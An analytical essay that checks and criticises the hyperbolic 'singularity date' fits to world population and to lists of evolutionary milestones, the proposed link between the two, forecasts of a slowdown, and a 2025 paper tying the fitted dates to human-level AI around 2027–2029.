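Von Foerster and colleagues also estimated how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the equation and the world's population up to their own time. They put Charlemagne's error at no more than 300 years, Elizabeth I's at 110 and Napoleon's at 30. For 1960 they gave a margin of about 10 years, wider than the ±5.5 from their fit. Each margin is about 14 to 26 percent of the time then remaining until 2027. The predicted date therefore becomes more precise as it approaches, provided population stays on the curve.

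Bellina and colleagues misread this passage, in which 300 years and 30 years are margins of error around 2027. Charlemagne's estimate would have fallen between about 1727 and 2327, and Napoleon's between 1997 and 2057. Bellina and colleagues write instead that Charlemagne would have projected a singularity 300 years ahead and Napoleon one 30 years ahead, which would mean dates of about 1100 and 1840. The examples therefore do not support their claim that the date changes greatly with the last observation, though the slower growth since the 1970s does.

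Their own fit gives a date of 2084 ± 0.6. They fitted population estimates from 1000 to 2020 with the same method as for the milestones, using 1/N in place of the gaps. They again forced the line through the last point, 7.79 billion people in 2020. Korotayev's hyperbola would already have reached 30.7 billion in that year, so that choice alone rules out a date as early as 2026 unless the curve no longer fits the older data.

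The stated error of 0.6 years is too small even for this method. The slope of the line has an error of about 3 percent, and 3 percent of the 64 years between 2020 and 2084 is about two years. The new curve also fits the past badly, which is a larger problem. With the published constants, it gives 4.0 billion people in 1960, when there were 3 billion, and 1.15 billion in 1650, when there were about half a billion. Bellina and colleagues also use the fit to predict growth of about 120 million people a year. They regard this as close to the actual average of 75 million for 2020 to 2023, but it is 60 percent too high.

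The date of 2084 comes from fitting a single hyperbola to both a period when population growth was speeding up and a period when it was slowing down, so it does not correct the 1960 estimate. Fitting only the years since 2011 would give an even later date, around 2107.

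## The proposed link between population growth and the pace of milestones

Korotayev writes that the population curve and the milestone curves, which have similar shapes, describe "two different aspects of the same global macroevolutionary process". He devotes an appendix of his 2018 article to the connection. The argument relies on calculations by Alexey Fomin and begins with a mismatch between the curves' equations.

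### A level and a rate

The population hyperbola gives a level, the number of people alive, while the milestone hyperbola gives a rate, the number of milestones per year. The milestone rate should therefore be compared with the number of people added each year, and population with n, the number of milestones so far. The table gives all four formulas, in which A, C₁ and C₂ are constants.

| | World population | Milestones |
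|---|---|---|
| Level | N = C₂/(t* − t) | n = A − C₁ ln(t* − t) |
| Growth per year | dN/dt = C₂/(t* − t)² | dn/dt = C₁/(t* − t) |

As the time left before the singularity date falls from 1,000 years to 100, population rises tenfold and its yearly growth rises a hundredfold. The milestone rate rises tenfold, but the count goes up by only two or three. With Panov's α of 2.67 and 4 billion years of life, A is about 22.5 and C₁ is about 1.02. The formula gives a count of 18.1 for 1950, the date of milestone 18 on Panov's list. One day before the singularity date, the count is still below 29, while Korotayev's population formula gives 78 trillion people.

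Korotayev treats n as the level of complexity on the planet, so each milestone adds one unit. Modis assumed that a milestone adds more complexity the sooner the next one follows. Under Modis's assumption, total complexity would rise as 1/(t* − t), as population did. The mismatch between the growth of complexity and population therefore depends partly on how one defines complexity.

### Fomin's derivation

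Fomin noticed that world population grew by roughly the same factor, about 2.8, from each of Panov's milestones to the next. The intervals between milestones shrank by a similar factor. Korotayev reports that both factors average between 2.5 and 2.8, close to Panov's α.

In hyperbolic growth, population triples each time the years remaining until the singularity date fall to a third. Korotayev's version of the population curve gives 215 million people in 1027, 645 million in about 1694 and 1,935 million in about 1916. The first tripling takes 667 years and the next 222. If each tripling brings one milestone, each interval between milestones is a third of the one before, so the milestone rate triples along with population.

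The general argument replaces three with α. If population grows by a factor of α with each milestone, then

N = k·αⁿ

where k is a constant. Population also follows the hyperbola, so

k·αⁿ = C₂/(t* − t)

Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

n = [ln(C₂/k) − ln(t* − t)]/ln α

Only the last logarithm changes with time, and its derivative, including the minus sign, is 1/(t* − t). Therefore

dn/dt = (1/ln α)/(t* − t)

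This is the milestone hyperbola, and its singularity date is the same as the population curve's. The constants C₂ and k have dropped out, so the result depends only on the factor by which the population grows between milestones, not on the population's size.

The predicted constant, 1/ln α, is about 1.02 for Panov's α, but Korotayev's fitted value is 1.886. Fixing the exponent at 1 lowers the fitted value to about 1.67, and most of the remaining difference comes from dating each rate to the start of its interval. If the remaining time shrinks from x to x/α, the interval is x(1 − 1/α) years long, and the rate multiplied by x is

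α/(α − 1)

For an α of 2.67 this is 1.60, close to the refitted 1.67. The same series can therefore yield both 1.02 and 1.886, and the gap between them is not evidence against Fomin.

### How well the population estimates fit

In a later version of the article, in *The 21st Century Singularity*, Korotayev tests the link directly by comparing the milestone rates in the human part of Panov's series with Michael Kremer's estimates of world population. He finds a correlation of 0.997. For Leonid Grinin's list of technological transitions, the correlation from 8000 BCE to 1950 is 0.992.

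These correlations are less impressive than they look, because the figures for the last two centuries dwarf all the earlier ones. The line through Grinin's data is roughly

rate = 0.00002 × (population in millions) − 0.001

which is negative for any population below about 50 million. On Kremer's estimates, that covers everything before about 1000 BCE. If the rate were proportional to population, the line would pass through zero.

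Person-years are a stricter test. If the milestone rate is proportional to population, then population multiplied by the years to the next milestone should be the same for every milestone. Korotayev's fitted constants imply about 114 billion person-years per milestone (215 billion divided by 1.886). The table uses Panov's dates and Kremer's population estimates, interpolated where necessary.

| Panov milestone | Population, millions | Growth since previous milestone | Years to next milestone | Person-years, billions |
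|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper Palaeolithic | 3.2 | | 29,500 | 94 |
| Farming | 4.3 | 1.3 times | 5,000 | 22 |
| First states | 10 | 2.3 times | 2,850 | 29 |
| Axial Age | 81 | 8.1 times | 1,165 | 94 |
| Middle Ages | 196 | 2.4 times | 985 | 193 |
| Printing | 425 | 2.2 times | 335 | 142 |
| Steam power | 1,110 | 2.6 times | 115 | 128 |
| Information revolution | 2,516 | 2.3 times | 41 | 103 |

The average growth factor is about 2.6, in line with Fomin's result, but the individual factors range from 1.3 to 8.1. From the Axial Age onwards, the person-years per interval stay within a factor of about two. The two intervals between the start of farming and the Axial Age contain only a quarter or a fifth as many person-years as Korotayev's constants imply. The correlation in this table is about 0.96 when calculated on logarithms, which give early and late milestones equal weight. That is still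 high, but it is based on eight points, and the oldest population figures are little more than educated guesses.

The agreement between Fomin's two averages adds little evidence of its own for a causal link. If population and the milestone rate both followed hyperbolas towards about the same date for unrelated reasons, the remaining time would still shrink by some factor between milestones, and population would grow by that same factor. Fomin's test would then give the same result, so the case for a causal link needs a mechanism.

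### Population as the cause

Kremer's theory of population and technology offers a possible link between population growth and the pace of milestones. Korotayev (2022) argues that the milestones after 40,000 BCE correspond closely to technological breakthroughs in both lists, so their pace roughly measures the pace of technology. In Kremer's theory, the percentage growth rate of technology is proportional to population, N. If each milestone multiplies technology by a constant factor α, the milestone rate is therefore also proportional to N. Population also rises in proportion to technology, so after n milestones N = k·αⁿ, where k is a constant.

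This makes the link plausible for the period before the demographic transition. It also shows that the link contains two separate claims, which are equivalent only while population follows the hyperbola. Differentiating N = k·αⁿ gives

dn/dt = (1/ln α) × (1/N) dN/dt

so on this version the milestone rate depends on the percentage growth of population, not on its size. World population grew by about 1.1 percent a year between 2011 and 2026, which implies one milestone roughly every 90 years. If the rate depends on the number of people instead, today's 8.3 billion should produce a milestone about every 12 years, since there are more than three times as many people as in 1950.

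The version that links the pace of milestones to the number of people is easier to defend now, because technology has kept improving while birth rates have fallen. But Panov's list stops in 1991, so it cannot show which version is right.

### Before there were people

Eleven of Panov's 20 milestones came before the Upper Palaeolithic, and human population growth cannot have determined the timing of the Cambrian explosion. Korotayev's population equation gives 54 people at the origin of life. Bellina and colleagues mention a similar oddity in the 1960 paper, which extended the curve back to a single person, "Adam", almost 200 billion years ago.

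Korotayev accordingly limits the link to what he calls the social phase of history. Fomin stated his result more generally, for "evolutionary units", which include biological populations as well as people. To extend the link to earlier periods, someone would have to find a quantity that grew about 2.7-fold at each milestone from the first cells to the Neanderthals, along a curve with the same singularity date. Without such a quantity, the link does not explain Korotayev's most surprising claim, that a single curve fits the record both before and after humans appeared.

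Fomin's derivation assumes hyperbolic population growth, which may not hold even for the whole human part of the series. Valentin Kononov, in *Мистика и истина гиперболического закона*, argues that the evidence for such growth comes almost entirely from estimates for 1650 to 1970. In other periods, he finds, population followed different laws, and phases of growth alternated with stagnation. Only two of Panov's milestones, those of the 1830s and 1950, fall between 1650 and 1970. This objection applies to Fomin's derivation but not to the person-years check, which does not assume a hyperbola.

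### Combinations and pairs

Bellina and colleagues reject the link. They write that Korotayev and others "mistakenly equate" the two patterns, which in their view come from different processes. Their models build on the biologist Stuart Kauffman's theory of the adjacent possible, the set of things that do not yet exist but are one step away from what does. A locomotive, for example, became possible in this sense once there were steam engines and rails.

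For milestones, they assume that any group of existing elements can combine to produce a new one. Three elements form seven groups (three single elements, three pairs and one trio), and a fourth element raises the total to 15. Larger groups are less likely to succeed, so each additional member multiplies the chance by p, a number between 0 and 1. Adding up all the groups of M elements gives approximately

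dM/dt = ν(1 + p)^M

where ν is a constant that sets the time scale. Each new milestone multiplies the rate by 1 + p, and the rate follows a hyperbola.

The population model counts only pairs, which makes growth proportional to N², so the hyperbola describes the population level. The two models therefore differ in whether the hyperbola describes a level or a rate, a distinction Korotayev had already drawn in 2018.

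Bellina and colleagues' models do not refute Fomin's proposed link between population growth and the pace of milestones. They chose different assumptions for population and milestones, and they say they know of no specific mechanism behind the milestones, so a good fit would not show that the processes differ. Their milestone equation also has the same form as Fomin's, with 1 + p in place of α. If both of their equations hold and have the same singularity date, then N is proportional to (1 + p)^M, which is Fomin's starting assumption. Their refitted dates differ, but mostly because of how they fitted the curves.

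The milestone model also fits the data poorly. Bellina and colleagues estimate p at 0.670 for Modis's list and 0.837 for Panov's, and interpret it as the fraction of possible combinations that succeed. Since p cannot exceed 1, the milestone rate can at most double with each milestone. In the lists, it rises by an average factor of about 2.1 for Modis–Kurzweil and 2.7 for Panov. With the published constants for Panov's list, the equation gives one milestone per 44,000 years in 1950, when the real interval was 41 years. Bellina and colleagues warn that the continuous formula can be inaccurate where intervals are long, but a thousandfold error leaves little support for their interpretation of p.

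Their work on United States patents is more useful here. They model patents as combinations of technological codes, the categories the patent office assigns to inventions. The number of codes grew linearly until about 1980, while the number of patents grew exponentially, with no singularity. The milestone model produces a hyperbola because each new milestone becomes an ingredient for later ones, whereas new patents in the patent model do not add to the stock of codes. Combining old things into new ones is therefore not enough to produce a singularity.

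The objection has some force against Korotayev's wider claim. Growth becomes hyperbolic whenever it feeds back on itself strongly enough, whether through inventors, pairs or combinations, so finding hyperbolic growth in two series is weak evidence that the same process produced both.

### Korotayev's caution about the dates

Korotayev warns in a footnote against taking the similar dates too seriously, noting that they came from different regressions on very different series. The population fit was made more than 50 years before the one for Panov's series. Yet he concludes in his appendix that the shared form of the equations is "by no means a coincidence".

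The two remarks are compatible if the first concerns the dates and the second the form of the curves. But Fomin's derivation gives both curves the same date, so a link between population and milestones would be a reason to expect the dates to agree, though not to the year, because the error in Panov's date is too large. The match between 2026.87 and 2027 is therefore mostly luck, whether or not population drove the milestones.

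## The case for reading the date as the start of a slowdown

If population growth and the pace of milestones belong to one process, the fate of the population curve may be a guide to the future of the milestone curve. Korotayev uses this idea to argue that the singularity dates point to a slowdown and not to a leap in technology. His argument has three premises:

1. The pace of milestones has followed the same kind of curve as world population, with almost the same singularity date.
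2. World population left its curve in the early 1970s, about half a century before that date, and its growth has been slowing since.
3. Both curves describe the same underlying process, so they should break down in similar ways.

He concludes that the milestone curve will also give way to a slowdown, and that this slowdown "has also already begun".

### The turn in 1973

Korotayev dates the inflection point to 1973, when the hyperbolic growth of world population and economic output began to give way to a long slowdown. He finds support in the work of Sergey Grinchenko, who calculated a singularity date of 1981 and described the years after it as a period of slowing evolution. But Grinchenko places the start of the slowdown at his singularity date, whereas Korotayev places it about half a century before his own.

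The milestone lists contain almost no information about 1973. In each list, the year falls between two milestones, 1950 and 1995 in the Modis–Kurzweil series and 1950 and 1991 in Panov's. Neither list shows a slowdown, since Panov's rate for 1950 lies almost exactly on the fitted hyperbola and the Modis–Kurzweil rate lies closer to it than a typical point does.

Korotayev's claim that the milestone curve fits the record "at least between 4 billion BCE and the present" is also in tension with his claim that the slowdown began decades ago. If the slowdown began in 1973, the last gap in each list is longer than it would be on a hyperbola, so the fitted singularity dates are too late. He avoids this problem with population by ending his fit in 1970. He could not do the same with the milestones, because without the events of the 1990s the best-fitting dates are about 2005 and 2058.

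Economic output makes the timing harder to generalise. Population left its curve about 54 years before its singularity date of 2027, but output left its curve only 32 years before its date of 2005. Counting back the same intervals from 2029 would put the turn in the milestone series in 1975 or 1997. Korotayev could reply that population and output both turned in 1973 because they share a cause. That is plausible, but 1973 would then come from population and economic history rather than from the singularity date.

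### What the analogy implies about the pace of change

World population has more than doubled since 1973. If the milestone rate had grown in proportion to population, it would have doubled too. Milestones would now be coming faster than ever, though their rate would be below the hyperbola.

One could instead compare the milestone rate with the number of people added each year, since both are rates, or with the population's percentage growth, as Fomin's derivation suggests. The three comparisons give different results.

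| Population figure | Around the turn | Recently | Change in the milestone rate, if proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3.9 billion (1973) | 8.3 billion (2026) | more than doubled |
| People added per year | 71 million (1960–1974) | 87 million (2011–2026) | rose by about a fifth |
| Percentage growth per year | 2.1 (1960–1974) | 1.1 (2011–2026) | fell by about half |

Of the three measures, only percentage growth gives a slower pace today than in 1973. But Korotayev was impressed by the match between the milestone rate and the number of people, and that measure implies the fastest pace today. The analogy therefore supports an end to hyperbolic acceleration much better than it supports a fall in the pace.

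### Evidence that innovation has slowed

Korotayev also cites about twenty works on slowing science, technology and economic growth, several of them his own. One of the most direct is *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005) by Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre. Huebner took the 7,198 events since the mid-fifteenth century from a published list of 8,583 important events in the history of science and technology, divided the number in each year by world population and fitted a modified bell curve.

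The curve peaks in 1873. Huebner estimated that technology had reached 85 percent of its economic limit by 2004, and that it would reach 90 percent in 2018 and 95 percent in 2038. He found a similar pattern in American patents per head, which peaked in 1916. Reason magazine (2005) reports that this rate had fallen by half by 1985 but recovered to 75 percent of its peak by 1999.

Huebner measures events per person, while Korotayev counts milestones per year. Multiplying Huebner's fitted curve by world population gives about 21 events a year in 1873 and a peak of about 41 around 1980. This yearly rate of innovation, the measure closest to Korotayev's, kept rising for a century after Huebner's per-person peak and began to fall soon after 1973.

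This fits Korotayev's date well, but part of the result comes from the choice of curve. A bell curve has to fall after its peak, and the only alternative Huebner considered was exponential growth. Huebner also notes that the list has 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions, which inflates the recent totals, while its compilers may have missed recent inventions whose importance was not yet clear. He named artificial intelligence among the inventions that might raise the rate again.

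David LePoire, who edited the 2020 Springer volume with Korotayev, sorted a list of discoveries in fundamental physics into 12 subfields and found that they followed a logistic curve (*Potential Economic and Energy Indicators of Inflection in Complexity*, 2013). The inflection point is around 1925, when quantum mechanics was taking shape, and the rise from 20 to 80 percent of the total takes about 210 years. On such a curve, physicists would now be making discoveries at about two-thirds of the 1925 pace, a gentle decline over a century. Some of this decline may be an effect of hindsight, because physicists have had longer to recognise the importance of older discoveries.

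Korotayev also cites the economist Robert Gordon, who describes recent technological change as "evolutionary and continuous" and blames it for weak economic growth. Poets&Quants (2019), a news site about business schools, contrasts this view with that of four researchers who accept that productivity growth has slowed but consider the current wave of innovation comparable to earlier booms.

Those researchers, Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, compared the texts of more than nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010. They gave a patent a high score if it differed from the patents of the previous five years but resembled later ones. The formula is

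importance = similarity to later patents / similarity to earlier patents

One study counted the top tenth of patents as breakthroughs and found three waves, in the mid- to late nineteenth century, in the 1920s and 1930s, and after 1980. The last wave does not fit a steady decline from either 1873 or 1973. It also conflicts with Korotayev's remark to IQ.HSE, an online publication of his university, that the number of truly important patents has fallen since the 1950s and 1960s.

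The patent scores also have weaknesses. They rank pasteurization and Morse code in the bottom fifth, and Kelly and colleagues warn that a surge of patents in one field, such as software, can make that field's patents look more influential than they are.

Research on citations also supports the slowdown. In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that scientific papers and patents had become less disruptive. They counted a work as disruptive if later authors cited it without also citing the earlier works it built on. Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, objected that the decline came from works with no recorded references, which get the highest possible score once anyone cites them and have become rarer in the databases.

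Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* by removing those works from their critics' preferred dataset. Average disruptiveness still fell by 15.53 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also found that the critics' data included millions of editorials, obituaries and books, among them 456 "For Dummies" guides. They cite nearly 100 studies that found a decline, along with several that found rising disruptiveness in young or fast-moving fields such as AI.

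The decline is probably real, but it is in the average paper or patent. Researchers publish far more papers than they did in 1945, so the number of disruptive papers each year may not have fallen. Huebner likewise found fewer innovations per person, not fewer in total. Both studies suggest that each important advance now takes more people, which would keep the pace of advances below a hyperbolic curve without necessarily reducing it.

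### Modis's forecasts for the next milestones

Modis puts the turning point at the internet, the last milestone on his list. He fitted a logistic curve to the complexity each milestone added, assuming that a shorter gap between milestones means more complexity. The curve reaches 50.1 percent of its ceiling at the internet milestone, so the gaps should now begin to lengthen.

Modis used this curve to forecast the next five milestones and compared the dates with those from an exponential curve. The last column of the table adds the dates from Korotayev's hyperbola, with half of the remaining time passing at each step.

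| Milestone after the internet | Logistic | Modis's "exponential" | Hyperbola ending in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2033 | 2009 | 2012 |
| 2 | 2078 | 2015 | 2020 |
| 3 | 2146 | 2018 | 2024 |
| 4 | 2270 | 2020 | 2027 |
| 5 | 2515 | 2021 | 2028 |

On the logistic curve, the gaps between future milestones grow from 38 years to 245. This roughly reverses the past trend, in which the gaps shrank from 314 years (following the Renaissance) to 45 years (following 1950).

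Modis's exponential curve plots complexity against milestone number rather than calendar time. On his fitted curve, complexity grows about 2.1-fold from each milestone to the next. The gaps between milestones therefore shrink by the same factor each time, as they do on a hyperbola, and the dates converge on about 2021. He is in effect comparing a logistic curve with a hyperbola that has a singularity date of 2021.

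Modis argued that the absence of all five milestones counts against the runaway trend. He is right about the curve that ends in 2021, since no endless run of milestones occurred that year. The missing milestones also count against Korotayev's hyperbola, though less strongly. It predicts three turning points on the scale of nuclear energy between the internet and late 2026, and three are hard to name.

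Modis says that the logistic and exponential curves fit the data about equally well except at the last point, the gap from 1950 to 1995. That gap is 45 years, but his exponential gives about 29. The data therefore do not establish the logistic curve. Its forecast that milestones will become rarer for centuries depends heavily on this one gap and on the choice of the internet as the milestone that ends it.

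The logistic forecast is also untested, because its first date is 2033. For that year, Modis suggests a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, and a human mission to Mars. If future compilers date such a cluster to the mid-2020s, the gap since the internet will be about 30 years, between the 38 years predicted by the logistic curve and the 17 predicted by the hyperbola. Paul Boyer, whose list Modis had used, proposed two bleaker future milestones without dating them: humans devastate other species and the environment, and then disappear.

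Modis adds an argument from physics, illustrated with a cup of coffee. Cream resting on top of coffee is easy to describe, and so is a fully mixed cup, but the swirls in between are complex. He reasons that complexity in a closed system rises and then falls, and that the world is now near the maximum. However, the Earth is not closed, because it receives energy from the Sun, and Modis himself calls the world of his milestones an open system. The coffee example also does not show why the maximum should come in the 1990s instead of a billion years later.

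### LePoire's nested phases

LePoire also expects a logistic curve, but he gives reasons for the slowdown that do not depend on the milestone list. He divides the history of complexity into the evolution of life, of humans and of civilization, which began roughly five billion, five million and five thousand years ago. Each phase has therefore been about a thousand times shorter than the one before. LePoire calculates that if the pattern continued, the next phase would last five years and the one after it two days, leaving no time to develop and test new technologies or adapt to them.

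In *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, LePoire suggests that each phase contains about six transitions, each about three times as fast as the last. Six such steps multiply the speed by 729, close to the thousandfold change between phases.

Half of a logistic curve's growth comes after its inflection point, so LePoire suggests that three more phases may follow, beginning with one in which people enhance themselves through biotechnology and closer links with computers. He expects progress to continue but stop accelerating, because energy will cost more, natural resources are limited, fundamental discoveries in physics are becoming rarer, and societies must spend more on maintaining the environment.

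LePoire's own indicators of a slowdown are mixed. In the 1970s, the physicist Cesare Marchetti used logistic curves to forecast how the world would replace one energy source with another, but LePoire reports that the shares of the main sources stayed stable after 1980. He also reasoned that productivity around the world would converge if innovations were spreading faster than the leading countries could create new advantages, but the leaders' advantage was still growing in his data.

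In *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, LePoire later asked how close a society can come to its singularity date before it stops accelerating. LePoire suggests that this may depend on resources, and imagines alternative histories without fossil fuels or with a rapid shift to nuclear energy. A planet without oil might have slowed down earlier, and easier access to energy might have allowed another round of acceleration. Resources seem a more realistic basis for the timing than population, and they would mean that two civilizations on the same hyperbola could stop accelerating at very different times. LePoire (2023) also considers whether the burdens of additional complexity could begin to outweigh its benefits, which would bring decline instead of a levelling off.

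### Nazaretyan's mid-century transition

Akop Nazaretyan, a Russian scholar of Big History, sees the same acceleration as a sign of a much deeper change. In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle* (2017), he argues that the hyperbola becomes vertical around the middle of this century. He agrees that evolution cannot keep following it, but infers that a transition comparable to the emergence of life must occur before 2100.

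He describes three possible outcomes. Civilization could collapse, and the Earth could eventually become as lifeless as the Moon. Civilization could stabilize near its present complexity, though he thinks this would only postpone a collapse. Or it could reach a new level of complexity, with intelligence spreading beyond the Earth and influencing how the cosmos develops.

The outcome depends on what Nazaretyan calls the techno-humanitarian balance. The more powerful a society's technology, the more self-restraint its members need for it to survive. He argues that self-restraint has mostly kept pace with technology so far, since the share of people who die by violence has fallen over the millennia even as weapons have improved. Between 2000 and 2010, violence killed about 500,000 people a year in a population of almost seven billion. After 2011, however, he saw the situation worsen. He had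 once agreed with the astronomer Martin Rees that civilization had a 50 percent chance of surviving the century, but he now thought this too optimistic.

Korotayev replies that Panov's own date was 2004, and that Nazaretyan overlooked Panov's subsequent work on the slowdown of scientific and technological growth. He also applies his argument about population. Population growth followed a hyperbola with the same end date and then slowed, so he sees no reason to expect a leap from the hyperbola in the milestone series.

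The 95 percent range for Korotayev's dates extends to the mid-2070s, so it does not rule out the middle of the century. The two forecasts are also partly compatible, since a society could invent more slowly and still destroy itself with weapons it already had. Nazaretyan's concern about self-restraint does not depend on the hyperbolic fit, which counts every milestone as one equal step and so does not support his claim about the size of the transition.

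### The singularity date and the timing of a slowdown

A hyperbola has no inflection point. Differentiating y = C/(t* − t) twice gives

d²y/dt² = 2C/(t* − t)³

which is positive at every date before t*. The curve becomes steeper all the way to the singularity, so even a perfect fit would contain no sign of a coming slowdown. Korotayev gets the slowdown from the comparison with population, and LePoire gets it from limits on resources.

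Bellina and colleagues raise a similar objection. They accept that finite resources will probably slow growth, but their models include no such limits, so they call the singularity date "practically unrelated to any constraints or deceleration". This is slightly too strong for population. On the hyperbola, population has to grow by 4 percent a year when 25 years remain before the singularity, which is about as fast as any country's population has grown through births alone. World population therefore had to leave its curve by about 2002, even if families had gone on having as many children as before. Nobody knows of a similar ceiling on the number of milestones per year, so the objection holds for the milestone series.

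They also argue that a step-by-step model can pass the singularity date without becoming infinite. This holds for steps of a fixed length, such as a year, but not for their own steps from one milestone to the next. Suppose the rate y in a yearly model starts on the Modis–Kurzweil curve in 2000 and rises by y²/C each year. It reaches about 0.9 milestones a year in 2029 and about 4 a year in 2032. It always remains finite, but by 2036 it is almost 4 million a year, which is no more believable than an infinite rate. Yearly steps therefore delay the curve's failure by only a few years.

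The weak form of Korotayev's conclusion is that the milestone rate cannot follow the hyperbola all the way to its singularity date. This is almost certainly true and requires no evidence about population or patents. However, it is compatible with many futures, including steady exponential growth, a constant pace, a brief surge followed by a plateau, and collapse.

The strong form of this reading is that the pace of change will slow for good. The hyperbola does not support this, and the studies of innovation support it only in part. Korotayev's later forecast also makes the claim difficult to test. He told IQ.HSE during the Covid-19 pandemic that "we now live in a decelerating world", but that a new wave of acceleration would begin around 2030. This matches the two singularity dates from his work on technology, 2018 and 2106, the later of which he gave a margin of 20 to 30 years. The forecast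 would fit both slow progress in the 2020s and rapid progress in the 2030s. He also did not expect the new wave to match the size of the boom of the 1950s and 1960s, which is a more testable prediction, and recent progress in AI is the most obvious challenge to it.

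## The 2025 argument that the date marks human-level AI

In a 2025 paper, *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity*, Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev give the dates of 2027 and 2029 a different meaning from the one in Korotayev's earlier reanalysis. They put the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI at about human level across most intellectual tasks, at "close to one" by 2027–2029. Their reason is that these dates "surprisingly coincide" with those of the "evolutionary singularity", the point at which the milestone curves become infinite.

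The paper appeared in the *Herald of the Russian Academy of Sciences*. Askar Akaev, its lead author, trained as a mathematical engineer, became the first president of Kyrgyzstan and now studies complex systems at Lomonosov Moscow State University, where Ilyin also works.

Akaev and colleagues expect AGI to begin a "bifurcation time" of 15 to 20 years. In mathematics, a bifurcation is a point at which a system's possible courses change, often by splitting into several branches. If the period begins in 2027–2029, it would end between 2042 and 2049, a range that includes Kurzweil's 2045. They foresee a fundamental change in how humans evolve, and argue that humanity can take a "progressive" branch if people and AI work in symbiosis.

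Akaev described the branches in lectures in Almaty in October 2025. According to *The symbiosis of humans and AI opens up new horizons of knowledge* (2025), an article by his host university, KazNU, he said a benevolent AI could bring a new era of prosperity, while a competing one could push people out of intellectual and social roles. He thought AI might replace 25 to 50 percent of routine tasks, and warned that people have 20 to 30 years to secure control over AI before it could escape them.

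### What has changed since 2018

In 2018 Korotayev took the singularity dates as a sign that the pace of change would slow. His 2025 reprint still has that conclusion in its abstract, so both interpretations appeared under his name in the same year.

They partly agree. Korotayev has never expected the curve to reach infinity, and KazNU's *Askar Akayev gave a lecture on the development of mankind* (2025) quotes Akaev as saying that nature always avoids infinities. Akaev also expects population to stop growing at no more than 11.36 billion, about 37 percent above today's figure, but KazNU's accounts of the lectures mention no such limit for technology.

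AGI in 2027–2029 could also be the start of the wave of acceleration that Korotayev expected from around 2030, followed by a slowdown near the end of the century. He told IQ.HSE that medicine and "smart" self-regulating systems would lead that wave.

The two views of what AI will do are harder to reconcile. In the same interview, Korotayev rejected the idea that progress would escape human control and pass to AI. He said experts expected breakthroughs in only two or three of AI's 12 fields, and he expected the boom of the 2030s to leave world economic growth below its level in the 2000s. A fundamental change in human evolution is a much larger event than that, closer to the deep transition that Nazaretyan predicted and that Korotayev had seen no reason to expect.

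The fitted date of 2029 has been matched to two different developments, and the curve gives no basis for choosing between them. The 2025 argument links the date to human-level AI, but Korotayev had earlier compared it with Kurzweil's date for human immortality. In a note to the reprint, he suggests that a radical increase in life expectancy could itself count as "a sort of singularity".

### Whether the match makes AGI more likely

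Suppose that someone looks only at AI research and puts the chance of AGI by 2029 at 30 percent. For simplicity, suppose also that AGI will arrive in either 2028 or 2045. The match with the milestone curve can then change the estimate by Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the match is if AGI arrives in 2028 than if it arrives in 2045. If the singularity date is unrelated to AGI, the match is equally probable in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 30 percent.

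A generous reading treats each milestone list as an estimate of when AGI will arrive, with normally distributed errors and a standard error of 17 years. A fitted date of about 2028 is then only 1.65 times as likely if AGI arrives in 2028 as if it arrives in 2045. This raises the odds of AGI by 2029 from 30:70 to about 41:59. Treating the Modis–Kurzweil and Panov series as fully independent squares the ratio to about 2.7, which raises the probability to 54 percent. Raising it to 95 percent would take a ratio of about 44.

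So even on assumptions that favour Akaev and colleagues, the match cannot by itself make AGI by 2029 almost certain. Someone who is already that confident may be right, but nearly all of their confidence has to come from evidence about AI.

The paper's reference list also includes a 2020 study of technological growth by Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev, whose series gives other singularity dates, 2018 from past data and 2106 with forecasts added. Because AGI is a technology, a series of technological changes would seem more relevant to it than one that begins with the formation of the Milky Way, but neither of those dates matches the AGI forecasts. Korotayev told IQ.HSE that, judging by the data, a singularity had already occurred in 2018.

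Another difficulty is that milestones on a hyperbola come closer and closer together before the singularity date, but none falls on the date itself. The first milestone after the 1990s should have come in about 2012 on the Modis–Kurzweil curve and in about 2010 on Panov's.

If AGI arrives in 2028 and a future compiler makes it the next milestone, the gap will be 33 years in the Modis–Kurzweil series and 37 in Panov's. Multiplying each gap by Korotayev's value of C gives the singularity date it implies:

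- Modis–Kurzweil series: 1995 + 2.054 × 33 ≈ 2063
- Panov series: 1991 + 1.886 × 37 ≈ 2061

If AGI arrived on schedule, that would therefore suggest that the singularity is still more than thirty years away. A compiler could avoid this result by adding milestones between the 1990s and 2028, such as the smartphone or deep learning. But if the compiler chose them to fit the curve, their fit would not be evidence for it.

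### Where the AGI forecasts come from

Agreement between two forecasts means more if they rest on separate grounds. The paper cites two books by Kurzweil, who predicts human-level AI in 2029, but no survey of AI researchers.

That date is older than Kurzweil's use of Modis's list. *A Wager on the Turing Test*, which Kurzweil published in April 2002, sets out the rules of his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Modis's popular article, from which Kurzweil took the milestones, came out in 2003.

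Kurzweil bases the date on progress in computing. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he puts the power of the human brain at 20 million billion calculations per second and expects a thousand dollars to buy that much computation within about twenty years. He admits that the software is more controversial. According to AI Impacts' reconstruction of his 2005 book, he expected researchers to learn how the brain works in time because brain scanning was improving exponentially and the databases of scans were doubling about once a year. In an interview with O'Keefe (2013), *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, he again gave 2029 as the date and cited the exponential progress of hardware and software.

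None of these calculations uses the gaps between milestones. But Kurzweil had included an early version of his milestone graph in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), as Korotayev points out, so he held both ideas before he made the bet. His belief that all technology accelerates may have made him more confident in extending the hardware trend. The forecast is independent of Modis's dates, though probably not of the general idea of acceleration.

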